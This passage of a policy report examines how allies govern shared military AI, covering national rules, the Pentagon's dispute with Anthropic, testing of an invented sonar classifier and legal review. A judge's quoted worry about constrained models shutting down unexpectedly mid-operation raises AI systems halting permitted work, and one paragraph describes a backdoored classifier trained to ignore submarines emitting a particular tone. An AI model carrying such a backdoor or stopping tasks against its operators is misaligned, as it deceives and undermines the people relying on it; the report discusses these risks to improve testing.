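Allies appear in only one provision of the memorandum. It directs the intelligence agencies to study foreign AI that threatens the United States, and the Secretary of State to develop a strategy to "engage with allies and partners" and share findings as appropriate. The provision covers common threats but sets no terms for shared models. Trump separately ordered exchanges of data and models, but within a "national security enterprise" of American departments and agencies. The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 directive on AI and national security, which had told the Pentagon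 to study developing and using AI jointly with selected allies.

Another provision affects allies without naming them. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on. This is sensible, but a company in an allied country that supplied part of a shared model would need American approval before sending American forces even an urgent safety fix. The United States has not promised its allies similar protection. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, the Commerce Department imposed the licence requirement that cut off Anthropic's users abroad.

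### Britain, Australia, Canada and France

The British defence ministry's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, from November 2024. Like the American directive, it is mandatory inside the ministry but is not a statute. Unlike the directive, it applies to AI across defence, not only to weapons, so it would cover the hypothetical classifier whether or not the aircraft carried torpedoes. Each major defence organisation must have a senior officer who answers for responsible AI, and projects with greater ethical risk need higher-level approval. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement".

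Britain is also trying to move faster. Its new AI taskforce is exempt from standard controls, but it is unclear whether the exemption covers any of JSP 936.

At UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2019, Australia described its approach as a "system of control". It applies controls from design and testing through training to the orders for a particular mission, rather than relying on one decision at the moment of firing. The Australian government's general 2024 policy on responsible AI exempts the defence portfolio. In its 2017 defence policy, Canada promised "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force. Canada's 2024 military AI strategy, which aims for AI-enabled forces by 2030, makes ethics, safety and trust one of its lines of work. The strategy is a plan for building up rules and skills, and it does not give engineers criteria for passing or failing a model.

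France is more definite about weapons. In 2021 its defence ethics committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions under human command. The committee's advice isn't binding, but French ministers had already taken the same position. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

| Country | Main instrument and its force | Human control | Testing | Who answers | Waivers |
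|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09: binding inside the Pentagon | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Realistic tests, with more after changes | Three named senior posts at each stage | Deputy secretary for senior review; the new board for non-statutory rules |
| United Kingdom | JSP 936: binding inside the ministry | "Context-appropriate human involvement" for weapons | Evidence throughout the system's life | A senior officer in each major organisation | The ministry can change its own policy |
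| Australia | "System of control": a statement of national practice | Spread over the weapon's whole life | One of several stages of control | Officials and commanders at each stage | Depends on the underlying rule |
| Canada | 2017 defence policy and 2024 strategy: political commitments | "Appropriate human involvement" in lethal force | No general pass mark | The ordinary chain of command | Ministers can change the policy |
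| France | Ministerial policy, with the ethics committee's advice | No fully autonomous lethal weapons | The state procurement agency qualifies equipment | The human chain of command | Ministers can change the policy |

An American officer and a British one can both insist on "appropriate" human involvement and have quite different systems in mind. The five countries' legal obligations also differ. Britain, Australia, Canada and France have a treaty duty to review the legality of new weapons, and an American board can't release them from it. The United States carries out these reviews under its own policy.

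### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also set its own rules. In July 2025, Anthropic agreed to develop AI prototypes for the Pentagon under a deal worth up to $200 million (Wei and Shu, *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, 2026). The company would not let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Hegseth wanted those limits removed. In March 2026, after months of negotiation failed, he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Trump banned the company's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop all business with it.

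Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that a supplier's restrictions could compromise military operations. Engineers could test whether a model is reliable enough for a particular weapon, but the result would not settle whether the company or the government should decide on its use.

The courts have split. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations, along with Trump's ban and the order to contractors. She called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" and found them to be unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. Her order still lets the Pentagon stop buying Anthropic's model Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon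 can stop buying Claude*).

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. He relies on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed pro-executive rulings.

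NSPM-11 extends the Pentagon's position to other suppliers. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the memorandum as urging closer work with AI companies as long as they comply with the Pentagon's demands.

This affects allies in at least two ways. If Judge Lin had not blocked the order, a European contractor that also works for the Pentagon might have had to stop using Anthropic's models in unrelated work. An ally may also want the limits that the Pentagon rejects. France, for example, opposes fully autonomous lethal weapons, so it might welcome a supplier that refuses to support them. If American contracts require a version without such limits, France could either buy a different version and lose some interoperability,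 or take the American one and enforce the limits itself.

### One waived test and five ways to deal with it

In the invented example, suppose the engineers finish a new version of the classifier on day 0, and ordinary checks take ten days. B's policy also requires a 30-day trial at sea before any crew relies on a new version. A has the same rule, but a board in A waives it because a rival navy has just deployed a quieter submarine. A wants to use the new version on day 10, but B can't use it until day 40.

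#### Apply the strictest rule

All three navies wait until day 40. This is the simplest way to make sure nobody relies on an untested version, but it is not always the safest. For 30 days, A's crews must use an older version that may miss the new submarine. B's policy also overrides a decision about A's fleet that A's board had the authority to make.

Adopting the strictest national rule on each issue becomes more restrictive as the alliance grows. If country B has the strictest rule on testing, C on human approval and A on security, the combined rules are stricter than those of any one country. Some rules also can't be ranked by strictness. If A's contracts forbid a supplier from limiting lawful uses and B's policy requires such limits, no single contract can satisfy both.

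#### Apply the weakest rule

Everyone gets the new version on day 10. It may well work, and B would have a better chance of finding the quieter submarine. But B's crews would be relying on a model that their own government considers unready. B's ministers would have to change the policy or grant a waiver themselves, and explain that decision to the public if something went wrong.

A lasting agreement to follow the weakest rule would be much worse than a single exception, because any member could then lower the standard for all the others by waiving a test at home. Allies can agree to relax their policies, but they can't use such an agreement to escape their treaty duties.

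#### Agree on a common core

The three states could agree on a core set of tests that every version must pass, and each state could add its own requirements. NATO's standardisation agreements work somewhat like this, since members can sign with reservations.

If the sea trial is part of the core, A can waive it only on terms that all three have accepted. The American notification law is a good model for those terms. A would have to give its partners the reason for the waiver, a description of the system and an end date, preferably before the waiver takes effect. If the trial is only B's addition to the core, A starts using the new version on day 10 and B on day 40.

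In the second case, two versions are in use at sea for a month. A's alerts may reach B's officers through a shared command system, so B could still act on alerts from the untested version. Attaching a version number to each alert would solve much of this problem. The larger problem is that governments negotiating the core will be tempted to leave out the hardest subjects.

The European Defence Fund, through which the EU pays for joint military research and development, can't support lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over the selection of targets and the decision to attack in strikes against humans. This rule, set by the Fund's 2021 regulation, applies to every participant whatever their national policies, and a typical project needs at least three organisations from three EU or associated countries. The European Commission screens proposals for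 ethical problems and can refuse funding, which is the clearest penalty attached to any of the rules on human control discussed here.

The rule still leaves considerable room for autonomous systems. A weapon might qualify for funding if its crew could exercise control, even if they usually let it operate on its own. "Strikes against humans" clearly covers an attack on soldiers, but lawyers could dispute whether it covers a torpedo aimed at a crewed submarine. The regulation also exempts early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. It governs only what the Fund pays for, so a country could take a classifier from an eligible project and later use national money to build it into a fully autonomous weapon.

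#### Recognise each other's approvals

Mutual recognition lets ally B accept ally A's test result or approval in place of its own. It saves the most time when A has tested carefully in conditions close to B's. Hegseth's plan to have security authorisations accepted quickly applies the same idea within one department, where everyone answers to the same secretary.

The waiver exposes a weakness in this method, because A has approved the new version without a sea-trial result for B to examine. If B accepts the approval anyway, it relies on A's judgment that the threat is urgent enough to justify the risk, which may be right for A's patrol areas but not for B's.

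B could avoid this by recognising results but not approvals. It would then run the trial itself and finish on day 40, and A could use B's result to check its own decision. A could also send B its records of missed contacts and false alarms from days 10 to 40. These could reveal an obvious fault, but they wouldn't replace a controlled trial, because A's crews often won't learn what the classifier missed.

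#### Share the model but keep national control software

In the last method, the three navies share one model, and each state surrounds it with software that the state owns. Wei and Shu propose such a design in response to the Anthropic dispute. They want a state to keep control of six things: which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks pass between models, which version runs, what limits apply, what the system records, and who gives final approval.

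In Wei and Shu's design, one layer labels incoming data with its source and reliability. Replaceable models then analyse the data, but they can't issue commands. The state's own software checks their outputs against its rules, sends doubtful cases to a person and blocks any serious action until an authorised official approves it. The system logs each step so that operators can investigate a mistake or return to an earlier version. Wei and Shu argue that this arrangement lets allies use different models, as long as they have compatible ways to record where data came from, apply limits, keep logs and obtain human approval.

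The design handles the waived test fairly well. A's software allows the new version on day 10. B's software keeps the old version in service and runs the new one in the background, where it scores real recordings but shows nothing to the crew. B gets useful evidence for its trial without relying on the new version, and neither navy overrules the other.

Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual and report no experiment. They withhold their system's internal methods as trade secrets, so others can examine only the general plan. That plan has several limits when applied to the classifier.

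Control software can stop a false alert much more easily than it can recover a missing one. If the model gives a fishing boat a score of 0.9, B's software can send the contact to an analyst before anyone acts. But if the model gives a real submarine a score of 0.05, lowering the alert threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 wouldn't help, and lowering it to 0.05 would probably produce more false alarms than the crew could handle. Only a different model, another sensor or a person listening to the recording is likely to find that submarine.

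Replacing a model is also harder than connecting a new one. A and B built the classifier from recordings that no outside supplier has, so the realistic substitutes are an earlier version and human analysts. Even if B had a second model that produced scores in the same format, a score of 0.7 might be right nine times in ten from one model and only six times in ten from the other, so B would have to test each model and set a separate threshold for it.

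B also needs to hold the weights to control which version runs. Wei and Shu list a supplier's updates and withdrawal of access among the dangers, and recommend planning for a less capable fallback. They propose that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

The human-approval rule is also politically difficult. Wei and Shu want no model output to trigger the use of force directly, but the United States does not accept that as a general rule, since Directive 3000.09 allows weapons that engage targets without further human action. If allies wanted compatible approval rules for every weapon, they would have to negotiate the same disagreement that the software was meant to avoid. This matters less for the classifier, because its alerts already go through a crew before any weapon is used.

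The software itself also needs testing with each version of the model in service, because a mistake in one country's settings could hide a correct alert from its own crew.

#### Comparing the outcomes

With the same invented dates, the methods lead to the following results.

| Method | A starts using the new version | B starts using it | Main risk | Who gives up control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule | Day 40 | Day 40 | The older version misses the quieter submarine | A |
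| Weakest rule | Day 10 | Day 10 | Both navies rely on a version without a sea trial | B |
| Common core, with the trial as B's addition | Day 10 | Day 40 | B acts on A's untested alerts without knowing it | Neither, outside the core |
| Recognition of A's approval | Day 10 | Day 10 | B accepts a judgment in place of a test | B, until it withdraws recognition |
| Recognition of results only | Day 10 | Day 40 | A goes to sea before there is a result | Neither |
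| National control software | Day 10 | Day 40, after running it in the background | The software can't restore what the model misses | Neither, if both hold the weights |

The three navies would probably do best to combine these approaches. They could put a short list of tests and a duty to report waivers in the common core, recognise each other's test results but not approvals that rest on a waiver, and use national software to control when each fleet changes version. A could still act quickly in an emergency if it told B and C which test it had skipped. B would then know which of A's alerts to treat with more caution until it finished its own trial.

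## Testing and legal review before use

A 30-day sea trial like the one B requires can provide a lot of evidence or almost none, depending on how many submarines the crews encounter. Before C's navy relies on the hypothetical classifier, someone in C has to decide how much evidence is enough, collect it and sign for the result. C's lawyers must also decide whether using the classifier would be lawful, which requires much of the same evidence.

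### Accepting a model that others helped to build

The allied frameworks leave this decision to each state. C could start by writing down how it intends to use the classifier, which is to flag submarines within two kilometres of a sonobuoy, in warm water less than 200 metres deep, for a crew that checks every alert with a second sensor. It should also list what the approval excludes, such as deep water, a threshold below 0.6, or an attack based on an alert alone. Testers can then work out which recordings they need, and a commander can recognise when a patrol has left the tested conditions.

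C next needs the training records, especially the list of recordings used. A model can score well on a recording simply because it was trained on it, so C can't test the classifier on any recordings C contributed to the joint training. Before that training began, C should have set aside recordings of whole patrols for testing, rather than random clips, because two clips of the same trawler a minute apart are almost identical.

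C's engineers then run those recordings through the exact weights, software and threshold that the aircraft will carry. Tests often fall short of this standard. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the testing of major American weapons. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. One reason for the lower ratings was that some systems tested differed from the ones in service. DOT&E also often attached conditions when it approved test plans, for instance because they didn't sufficiently cover arctic and tropical environments. If American programmes plan too little tropical testing for their own equipment, C can't assume that A and B tested the classifier in warm water.

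The crew needs testing too. Suppose one recording in 1,000 contains a submarine, and the classifier flags 90% of submarines and 1% of everything else. Over 100,000 recordings, the crew would get 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so about one alert in 12 would be real. In a test with equal numbers of submarines and other recordings, the same classifier would give 90 correct alerts for every false one, so a crew that practised on that test would trust the alerts far too much.

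C should therefore make submarines nearly as rare in the crew's test as they are on patrol. The sessions will be long and dull, as patrols are. C can compare how well the crew performs alone, the classifier alone, and the two together. DOT&E also recommends carefully designed surveys of operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, which are often the only way to evaluate these problems.

The classifier will still have weaknesses after all this, and C should record them. For example, nobody may have tested the classifier in the monsoon season, or it may never have scored a recording of a neighbour's newest submarine. Each entry needs a precaution, a person responsible for it and a review date.

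The engineer who ran the tests can certify that the results are accurate, and a lawyer can sign the legal review. A named senior officer should be responsible for accepting or refusing the remaining risk. That officer should not be the project manager, who is under pressure to deliver. The officer's signature should cover one version of the model in one defined use. Liability for a test that later proves faulty is a separate legal matter.

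### How many trials C needs

Suppose C wants evidence that the classifier misses fewer than 1% of the submarines that pass within two kilometres of a buoy. One trial is one such encounter, and a miss is a failure. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the classifier would succeed in a single trial with probability 0.99 and in *n* independent trials in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. C wants a classifier that bad to have no more than a 5% chance of passing:

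0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

C therefore needs 299 trials without a miss. To support a failure rate below 0.1%, it would replace 0.99 with 0.999 and need 2,995. Dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the failure rate that a perfect score can rule out.

"95% confidence" here means that a classifier with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass at most one such test in 20. The chance that a classifier that passed is good enough is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how many bad classifiers reach the test.

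The number of seas covered by testing matters as much as the number of trials, because C's aircraft might patrol three seas with different depths, temperatures and background noise.

| Test, with no failures | Trials | What it supports with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One sea | 299 | A failure rate below 1% in that sea |
| Three seas, about 100 trials in each | 299 | Below 1% on average, but only below about 3% in each sea |
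| Three seas, 299 trials in each | 897 | Below 1% in each sea |
| The same test for 12 monthly versions | 10,764 a year | Below 1% in each sea, for each version |
| One sea, with a stricter standard | 2,995 | Below 0.1% in that sea |

The average in the second row applies only if C's aircraft meet submarines in the three seas in the same proportions as in the test. A classifier could miss no submarines in two of the seas and 3% in the third, and still average 1%.

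A test that allows no failures also rejects many good models. A classifier that misses one submarine in 200 comfortably meets C's standard but has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss. C could allow one miss if it ran 473 trials, but it would have to choose that rule before seeing any results. If engineers keep adding trials until the results look good, the 5% limit no longer holds.

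Nobody would expect the classifier to detect every distant or very quiet submarine, so C should estimate its detection rate for them instead. If the classifier detected the submarine in 90 of 100 independent encounters, the true rate would plausibly lie between about 82% and 95%. C could then decide whether its crews can work with a rate of about 82%.

#### What the calculation assumes

The arithmetic is valid only under several conditions:

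- The trials are independent, so one result does not help to predict the next.
- The encounters resemble the ones C's crews will have on patrol.
- The weights, software and threshold stay the same throughout the test.
- The testers know for certain when a submarine was present.

Independence is the easiest condition to break by accident. Suppose C has 300 recordings, made up of ten clips from each of 30 encounters. If the ten clips from an encounter all succeed or fail together, C has effectively run only 30 trials. A perfect score would then support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, although a report could truthfully mention 300 successes. Using the same submarine, buoy or day's weather for several encounters creates a similar problem. C should count encounters rather than clips, and vary the submarine, season and equipment between them.

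Random trials are also poor at finding backdoors. *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026) notes that tests under normal conditions may not reveal the effects of manipulated training data. If an adversary trained the classifier to ignore submarines that emit a particular tone, and none of the 299 recordings contained that tone, the classifier could classify all of them correctly. C would need separate tests in which specialists try to make the classifier fail.

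#### Paying for the trials

Real encounters are hard to arrange. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* reports that the US Navy still needs a mobile target that can accurately represent a diesel-electric submarine. Such submarines are very quiet on battery power and a likely threat in C's shallow sea. C could cheaply mix recorded submarine sounds into real background noise, but it would have to check the mixtures against real encounters.

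Monthly retraining increases the amount of testing, but C need not go back to sea 10,764 times a year because it can run stored recordings through each new version in a few hours. However, engineers who learn which recordings the classifier missed can adjust it to suit those recordings. After several rounds, the classifier's test scores will overstate how well it does at sea. C can slow this down by keeping the recordings away from everyone who trains the model, telling the trainers only whether a version passed, and replacing some of the recordings regularly.

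### When an ally's test can replace one's own

A and B have already tested the classifier, so C will want to use their work. A and B could share four things, each of which would save C a different part of the job.

| What A or B shares | What C can do with it | What C still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Test data: recordings and labels | Run the test on any version, at any threshold | Check the labels and add its own waters |
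| Methods: test plans, scoring software, the definition of a miss | Run a comparable test on secret recordings | Run the test |
| Results: preferably trial by trial | Skip trials that A or B ran in matching conditions | Confirm that the version and conditions match |
| Approval: the decision to use the model | Field the classifier quickly | Decide whether it accepts the same risk |

Test data are the most useful to C, but they also reveal the most about A's sensors. Test methods usually reveal much less, so they are a good thing to share first. Accepting an approval is a political choice as well as a technical one.

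C can reasonably use A's result in place of its own if A tested the same weights, software and threshold in water similar to C's, and counted misses the same way. C also needs to see the individual trials, because a summary wouldn't show that 300 clips came from 30 encounters. A's deep-ocean trials wouldn't meet the condition about water, but they would still help C by showing that the software doesn't crash or mishandle the sonobuoy's signal.

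#### Existing agreements

Allies already share tests of ordinary military equipment. In 2015 the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand made an agreement that DOT&E called a "test-once and use-by-all" framework. Under this and similar agreements, allies can plan a test together and share the results, pay to use one another's ranges, lend equipment, or exchange data in working groups. German forces, which had no tropical test site at home, tested their night-vision goggles at an American site in Panama. In the invented example, A and B could test the classifier in C's sea for the same reason.

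In a precedent from underwater acoustics, Norway and the United States agreed on three sea trials of American acoustic and oceanographic instruments aboard a Norwegian vessel, according to DOT&E's *International Test and Evaluation Program (ITEP)*. One aim was to measure how small-scale ocean movements affect the loss of sound over distance. C would need to know this about its own sea to judge how far A's sonar results apply there.

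The terms of a testing agreement can keep useful results from an ally. In autumn 2017 Britain and the United States tested air and missile defences off the Hebrides during an exercise with forces from nine nations. Their bilateral agreement allowed them to share the results only with each other, so Britain made separate arrangements with the other participants. The United States now also has a transatlantic agreement with Britain, France, Germany and Italy. If two allies signed an AI testing agreement that left out a third, they might be unable to give the third ally the results it needed.

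The agreement between Australia, Britain and the United States on testing the F-35 fighter is a closer precedent for testing a shared classifier. It runs from October 2023 to October 2033 and provides for shared test reports, fewer duplicate tests and help with investigating accidents. It also covers testing after the aircraft has entered service, which a classifier would need if it changed every month.

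None of the 33 arrangements that DOT&E listed for the 2024 fiscal year was specifically for testing a shared AI model. The closest were working groups with Germany and Italy on autonomous vehicles. The United States also shared methods with Germany by lending it instruments and software to standardise its test procedures and data analysis.

The AUKUS partners agreed in November 2024 to use one another's facilities and share technical information to test hypersonic systems, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. They could make a similar arrangement for AI, and NATO already plans to use its DIANA test centres in this way. But negotiating such an arrangement may take a while. GAO's *International Agreements* (2026) counted 73 new or amended American acquisition arrangements with foreign partners in fiscal 2022 and 58 in fiscal 2025. The count covers much more than testing, but officials blamed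 the drop on staff shortages and slow approvals, which would delay a testing agreement too.

### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

American test evidence is more valuable to allies if someone outside the programme has checked it. The Pentagon's testing-oversight office, DOT&E, does these checks for the largest American programmes and manages the Pentagon's testing agreements with allies. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Former officials said that its second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025).

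A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the testing office's capacity had clearly suffered. Staff who assess individual weapons said they had more programmes to cover, some outside their expertise, and thought this raised the risk that forces would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A halted support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

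DOT&E has since regained some posts. GAO counted 89 authorised civilian positions before the cut, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The naval team, whose expertise would be most relevant to a sonar classifier, fell from 15 positions to six, then rose to eight. DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in the 2025 fiscal year, partly because the office combined some entries.

DOT&E judged about the same share of tests adequate in 2025 as in the previous nine years. This is mildly reassuring about the programmes it examined, but there could be undetected problems in the ones it dropped. Cooperation with allies has continued, and two new test arrangements with Britain took effect in July and August 2025, after the cut.

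The effect on allies is probably gradual. They will still get results from the American military services, but fewer will come with a thorough independent check. DOT&E has also acknowledged that measuring the risks of AI-enabled systems takes expertise in software integration and data analysis, and it plans to study where recent staff cuts have left gaps. If A were the United States, C should ask who checked A's results and request the trial-by-trial data so its own engineers could repeat the analysis.

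### What the civilian AI institutes can add

Britain and Australia have begun to share AI test methods through civilian bodies. Under the memorandum of 25 May 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Australian AI Safety Institute will exchange information on what frontier models can do, share research findings and work on best practice for evaluations. DSIT also expects the memorandum to allow staff exchanges. The announcement does not commit either institute to accept the other's results, and it does not mention military or classified systems.

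In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, assessing their abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Joint testing depends on both institutes having access to the model, and the British institute did not have access to Mythos 5.1.

These institutes mainly study what harm people could do with a general-purpose model. C needs to know how often a narrow model misses submarines, and most of the evidence would be secret. If B's base model were a commercial one, an institute could still help by checking it for hidden behaviours or weak safeguards. Its findings would apply to the model before A, B and C fine-tuned it, so C would have to repeat the important tests on the finished classifier. Defence ministries could also borrow institute staff who have the necessary security clearances.

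### Legal review under Article 36

Before a state uses a new weapon, means or method of warfare, a legal review determines whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to carry out this review when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The protocol binds Britain and Australia but not the United States, which does not accept that any treaty or customary law obliges it to carry out its own reviews.

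Goussac and Liivoja argue that Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect the conventions and ensure respect for them, also creates a duty to review. In their view, a state that fields a military AI system without checking whether it can use the system lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. This argument would apply to the United States, which is a party to the conventions. It would also apply to systems that are not clearly weapons and systems that change after they enter service, and the hypothetical classifier could be both.

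The review should set conditions for lawful use, because whether much military AI is lawful depends on how forces use it. The classifier separates submarines from everything else, but it cannot tell an enemy submarine from a neutral or friendly one. C's lawyers might therefore approve it for directing a search but forbid an attack until the crew has identified the contact by other means. They may also have to look beyond the law of armed conflict to the law on when states may use force, which would apply if C relied on an alert in peacetime to justify firing in self-defence.

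Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, similarly argues that reviews can help commanders learn how to use complex technology lawfully. C's lawyers could do this by putting their conditions on a short card for the crew and using the crew test to check that people follow it.

Lawyers can't review a system without good tests, because they have to foresee what it will do in normal use. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they are carrying out the testing that lawful use depends on. Companies often hold much of the relevant information, and may be reluctant to release it because of trade secrets or fear of liability. C should secure access to B's test records in the original contract, while it still has some bargaining power.

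#### When retraining calls for a new review

Lawyers have usually reviewed a weapon at a fixed point and assumed that the review would stay valid while the weapon was in use. Retraining an AI model every month undermines that assumption. Goussac and Liivoja ask when a modification makes a system "new" enough to need another review, but there is no agreed answer. The Lieber Institute's December 2025 article *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* suggests learning from reviews of cyber weapons, which also evolve.

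According to a Belgian officer's account published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Belgium reviews any weapon that is new to its own arsenal, and any existing weapon whose function a modification alters. If C followed the first part of this rule, it would review the classifier even if A had used it for years. The second part is harder to apply to a trained model, because retraining can double the classifier's false alarms without changing its function, which could put more fishing boats in danger.

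C's lawyers could deal with this by approving limits on the model's use and performance instead of a single version. They would set the task, the waters, the crew's role, a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate. Engineers could then adopt a retrained version without a full review if tests showed that it stayed within those limits.

| Change to the invented classifier | Sensible legal response |
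|---|---|
| More recordings from the same sea; tests stay within the approved range | Record the check and continue |
| A lower alert threshold that causes more false alarms than the approved maximum | Reopen the review before use |
| Patrols in a new sea | Review the new test evidence and the likely civilian traffic |
| A new output that identifies the submarine's nationality | Conduct a new review, because crews may use it to choose targets |
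| Installation on a drone that can fire without a crew's approval | Conduct a new review of the whole weapon |

This approach depends on the quality of the tests. If C used 30 independent encounters to check a 1% limit, the lawyers could not know whether the new version was within the range. The lawyers should therefore specify the number of trials as well as the rate the classifier must achieve. Retraining during a flight would be especially hard to fit into this scheme unless C had already tested the limits within which the model could change.

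#### What C may take from an ally's review

C can save a lot of work by using A's description of the system, its test results and its legal reasoning, but C should make the final decision itself. The treaty puts the duty on each state, and C may have joined treaties that A has not. C's crews may also use the classifier in busier waters, where a false alarm is more likely to endanger civilians. If A were the United States, C would have to check whether A's lawyers had considered the obligations in Additional Protocol I.

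Governments have some experience of comparing how they review weapons. The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) describes a 2015 forum at which 14 states discussed their procedures, and presents British reviews as a way to assure allies that British weapons are lawful. The Lieber Institute's 2025 article *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* announced more detailed guidance for AI, a forthcoming set of good practices from a group of legal experts.

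Goussac and Liivoja think states can build confidence by sharing how and when they conduct reviews, and against which standards, without revealing the outcome of any review. They accept that states have legitimate reasons to keep outcomes and technical details secret. This seems right for states that only want reassurance about one another's weapons. But C would be using the same classifier as A, so it would need to know the conditions that A's lawyers had attached. If they had approved the classifier only for waters without fishing boats, a description of their procedure would not warn C's crews about the danger.

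## Who answers for the model's behaviour

A legal review makes an unlawful attack less likely, but it cannot rule one out. In the invented example, suppose that C is at war and one of its patrol aircraft torpedoes a contact that the classifier scored at 0.86. The contact is a fishing vessel from D, a country outside the conflict, and several of its crew die. Investigators find that A's analysts had labelled about 400 recordings of trawlers towing heavy gear as "submarine". B tested the classifier before release but missed the fault because its test recordings included hardly any such trawlers.

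International law determines which state has wronged D, and agreements among the allies determine how they divide the cost. Criminal and military law determine whether any individual faces punishment, while contracts and liability law determine what a company that supplied part of the model owes. Because these are separate questions, a state can pay without accepting that it broke the law. It can also break the law even if no individual committed a crime.

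### The rules on state responsibility

State responsibility is the international law that determines when a state must answer for a wrongful act and make reparation. The standard text is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct that the law attributes to it breaches one of its obligations. Five of the articles matter most for a shared model.

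| Article | Rule | Example from a joint AI project |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A state answers for its own organs, which include its armed forces | C answers for its aircrew, and A for its analysts |
| 6 | An organ that one state lends to another counts as the borrower's while it exercises the borrower's authority | A lends C an engineer who works only under C's orders |
| 16 | A state answers for aiding another's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would be wrongful for it too | A keeps improving a model that it knows C uses for unlawful attacks |
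| 17 | A state answers for a wrongful act that it directs and controls | B's officers run C's attack |
| 47 | If several states are responsible for the same act, the victim can hold each of them responsible but cannot recover more than its loss | A and C carry out one unlawful attack together |

Whether Article 6 applies depends on who gives the orders. If A's engineer works in C's headquarters but still takes instructions from A, the engineer's conduct remains attributable to A.

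Under Article 7, C is responsible for its crew's actions even if they ignored the card telling them to confirm every contact with a second sensor. C can't use its national law as a defence either, so a test waiver from a board in C would not help it against D.

A state responsible for a wrongful act must stop it if it is continuing, offer guarantees against repetition where the circumstances call for them, and make full reparation. In the hypothetical classifier case, C might offer such a guarantee by withdrawing the faulty version until A corrects the labels. C would also owe compensation for the vessel and the deaths, and perhaps a formal apology. The compensation could be lower if the vessel's captain had negligently ignored a warning to leave the area.

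The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of international organizations* (2011) sets out parallel rules for bodies such as NATO. When a state lends forces to an organisation but keeps some authority over them, the organisation answers for conduct over which it has effective control. Allies normally keep full command of the forces they assign to NATO, including the power to discipline and withdraw them, so the sending state will often answer for their mistakes. NATO could answer for its own staff, for example if they ran a classifier at a NATO headquarters and sent false alerts to national ships. A state does not become responsible for NATO's acts just by being a member.

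### Why the using state is the usual answer

The state that uses a model usually answers for the harm because the breach usually occurs when the model is used. C's crew released the torpedo, the crew are an organ of C, and C itself has the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. D does not have to prove which recording misled the classifier.

Some international lawyers think AI complicates state responsibility because the law attributes human conduct to states, but an operator who has seconds to accept or reject a machine's recommendation may have little real influence on the outcome. They would look instead at the officials who chose to deploy the system, how much those officials knew about its limits, and what conditions they set. Pacholska (2022) disagrees in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, arguing that AI raises no special difficulty for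 state responsibility, though it may complicate individual responsibility.

This disagreement makes little difference to D, because the crew and the officials both belong to C, but it matters more to an investigation. If the operator had no realistic way to check the alert, investigators should spend less time on the last two minutes in the aircraft and more on the approval that C signed months earlier.

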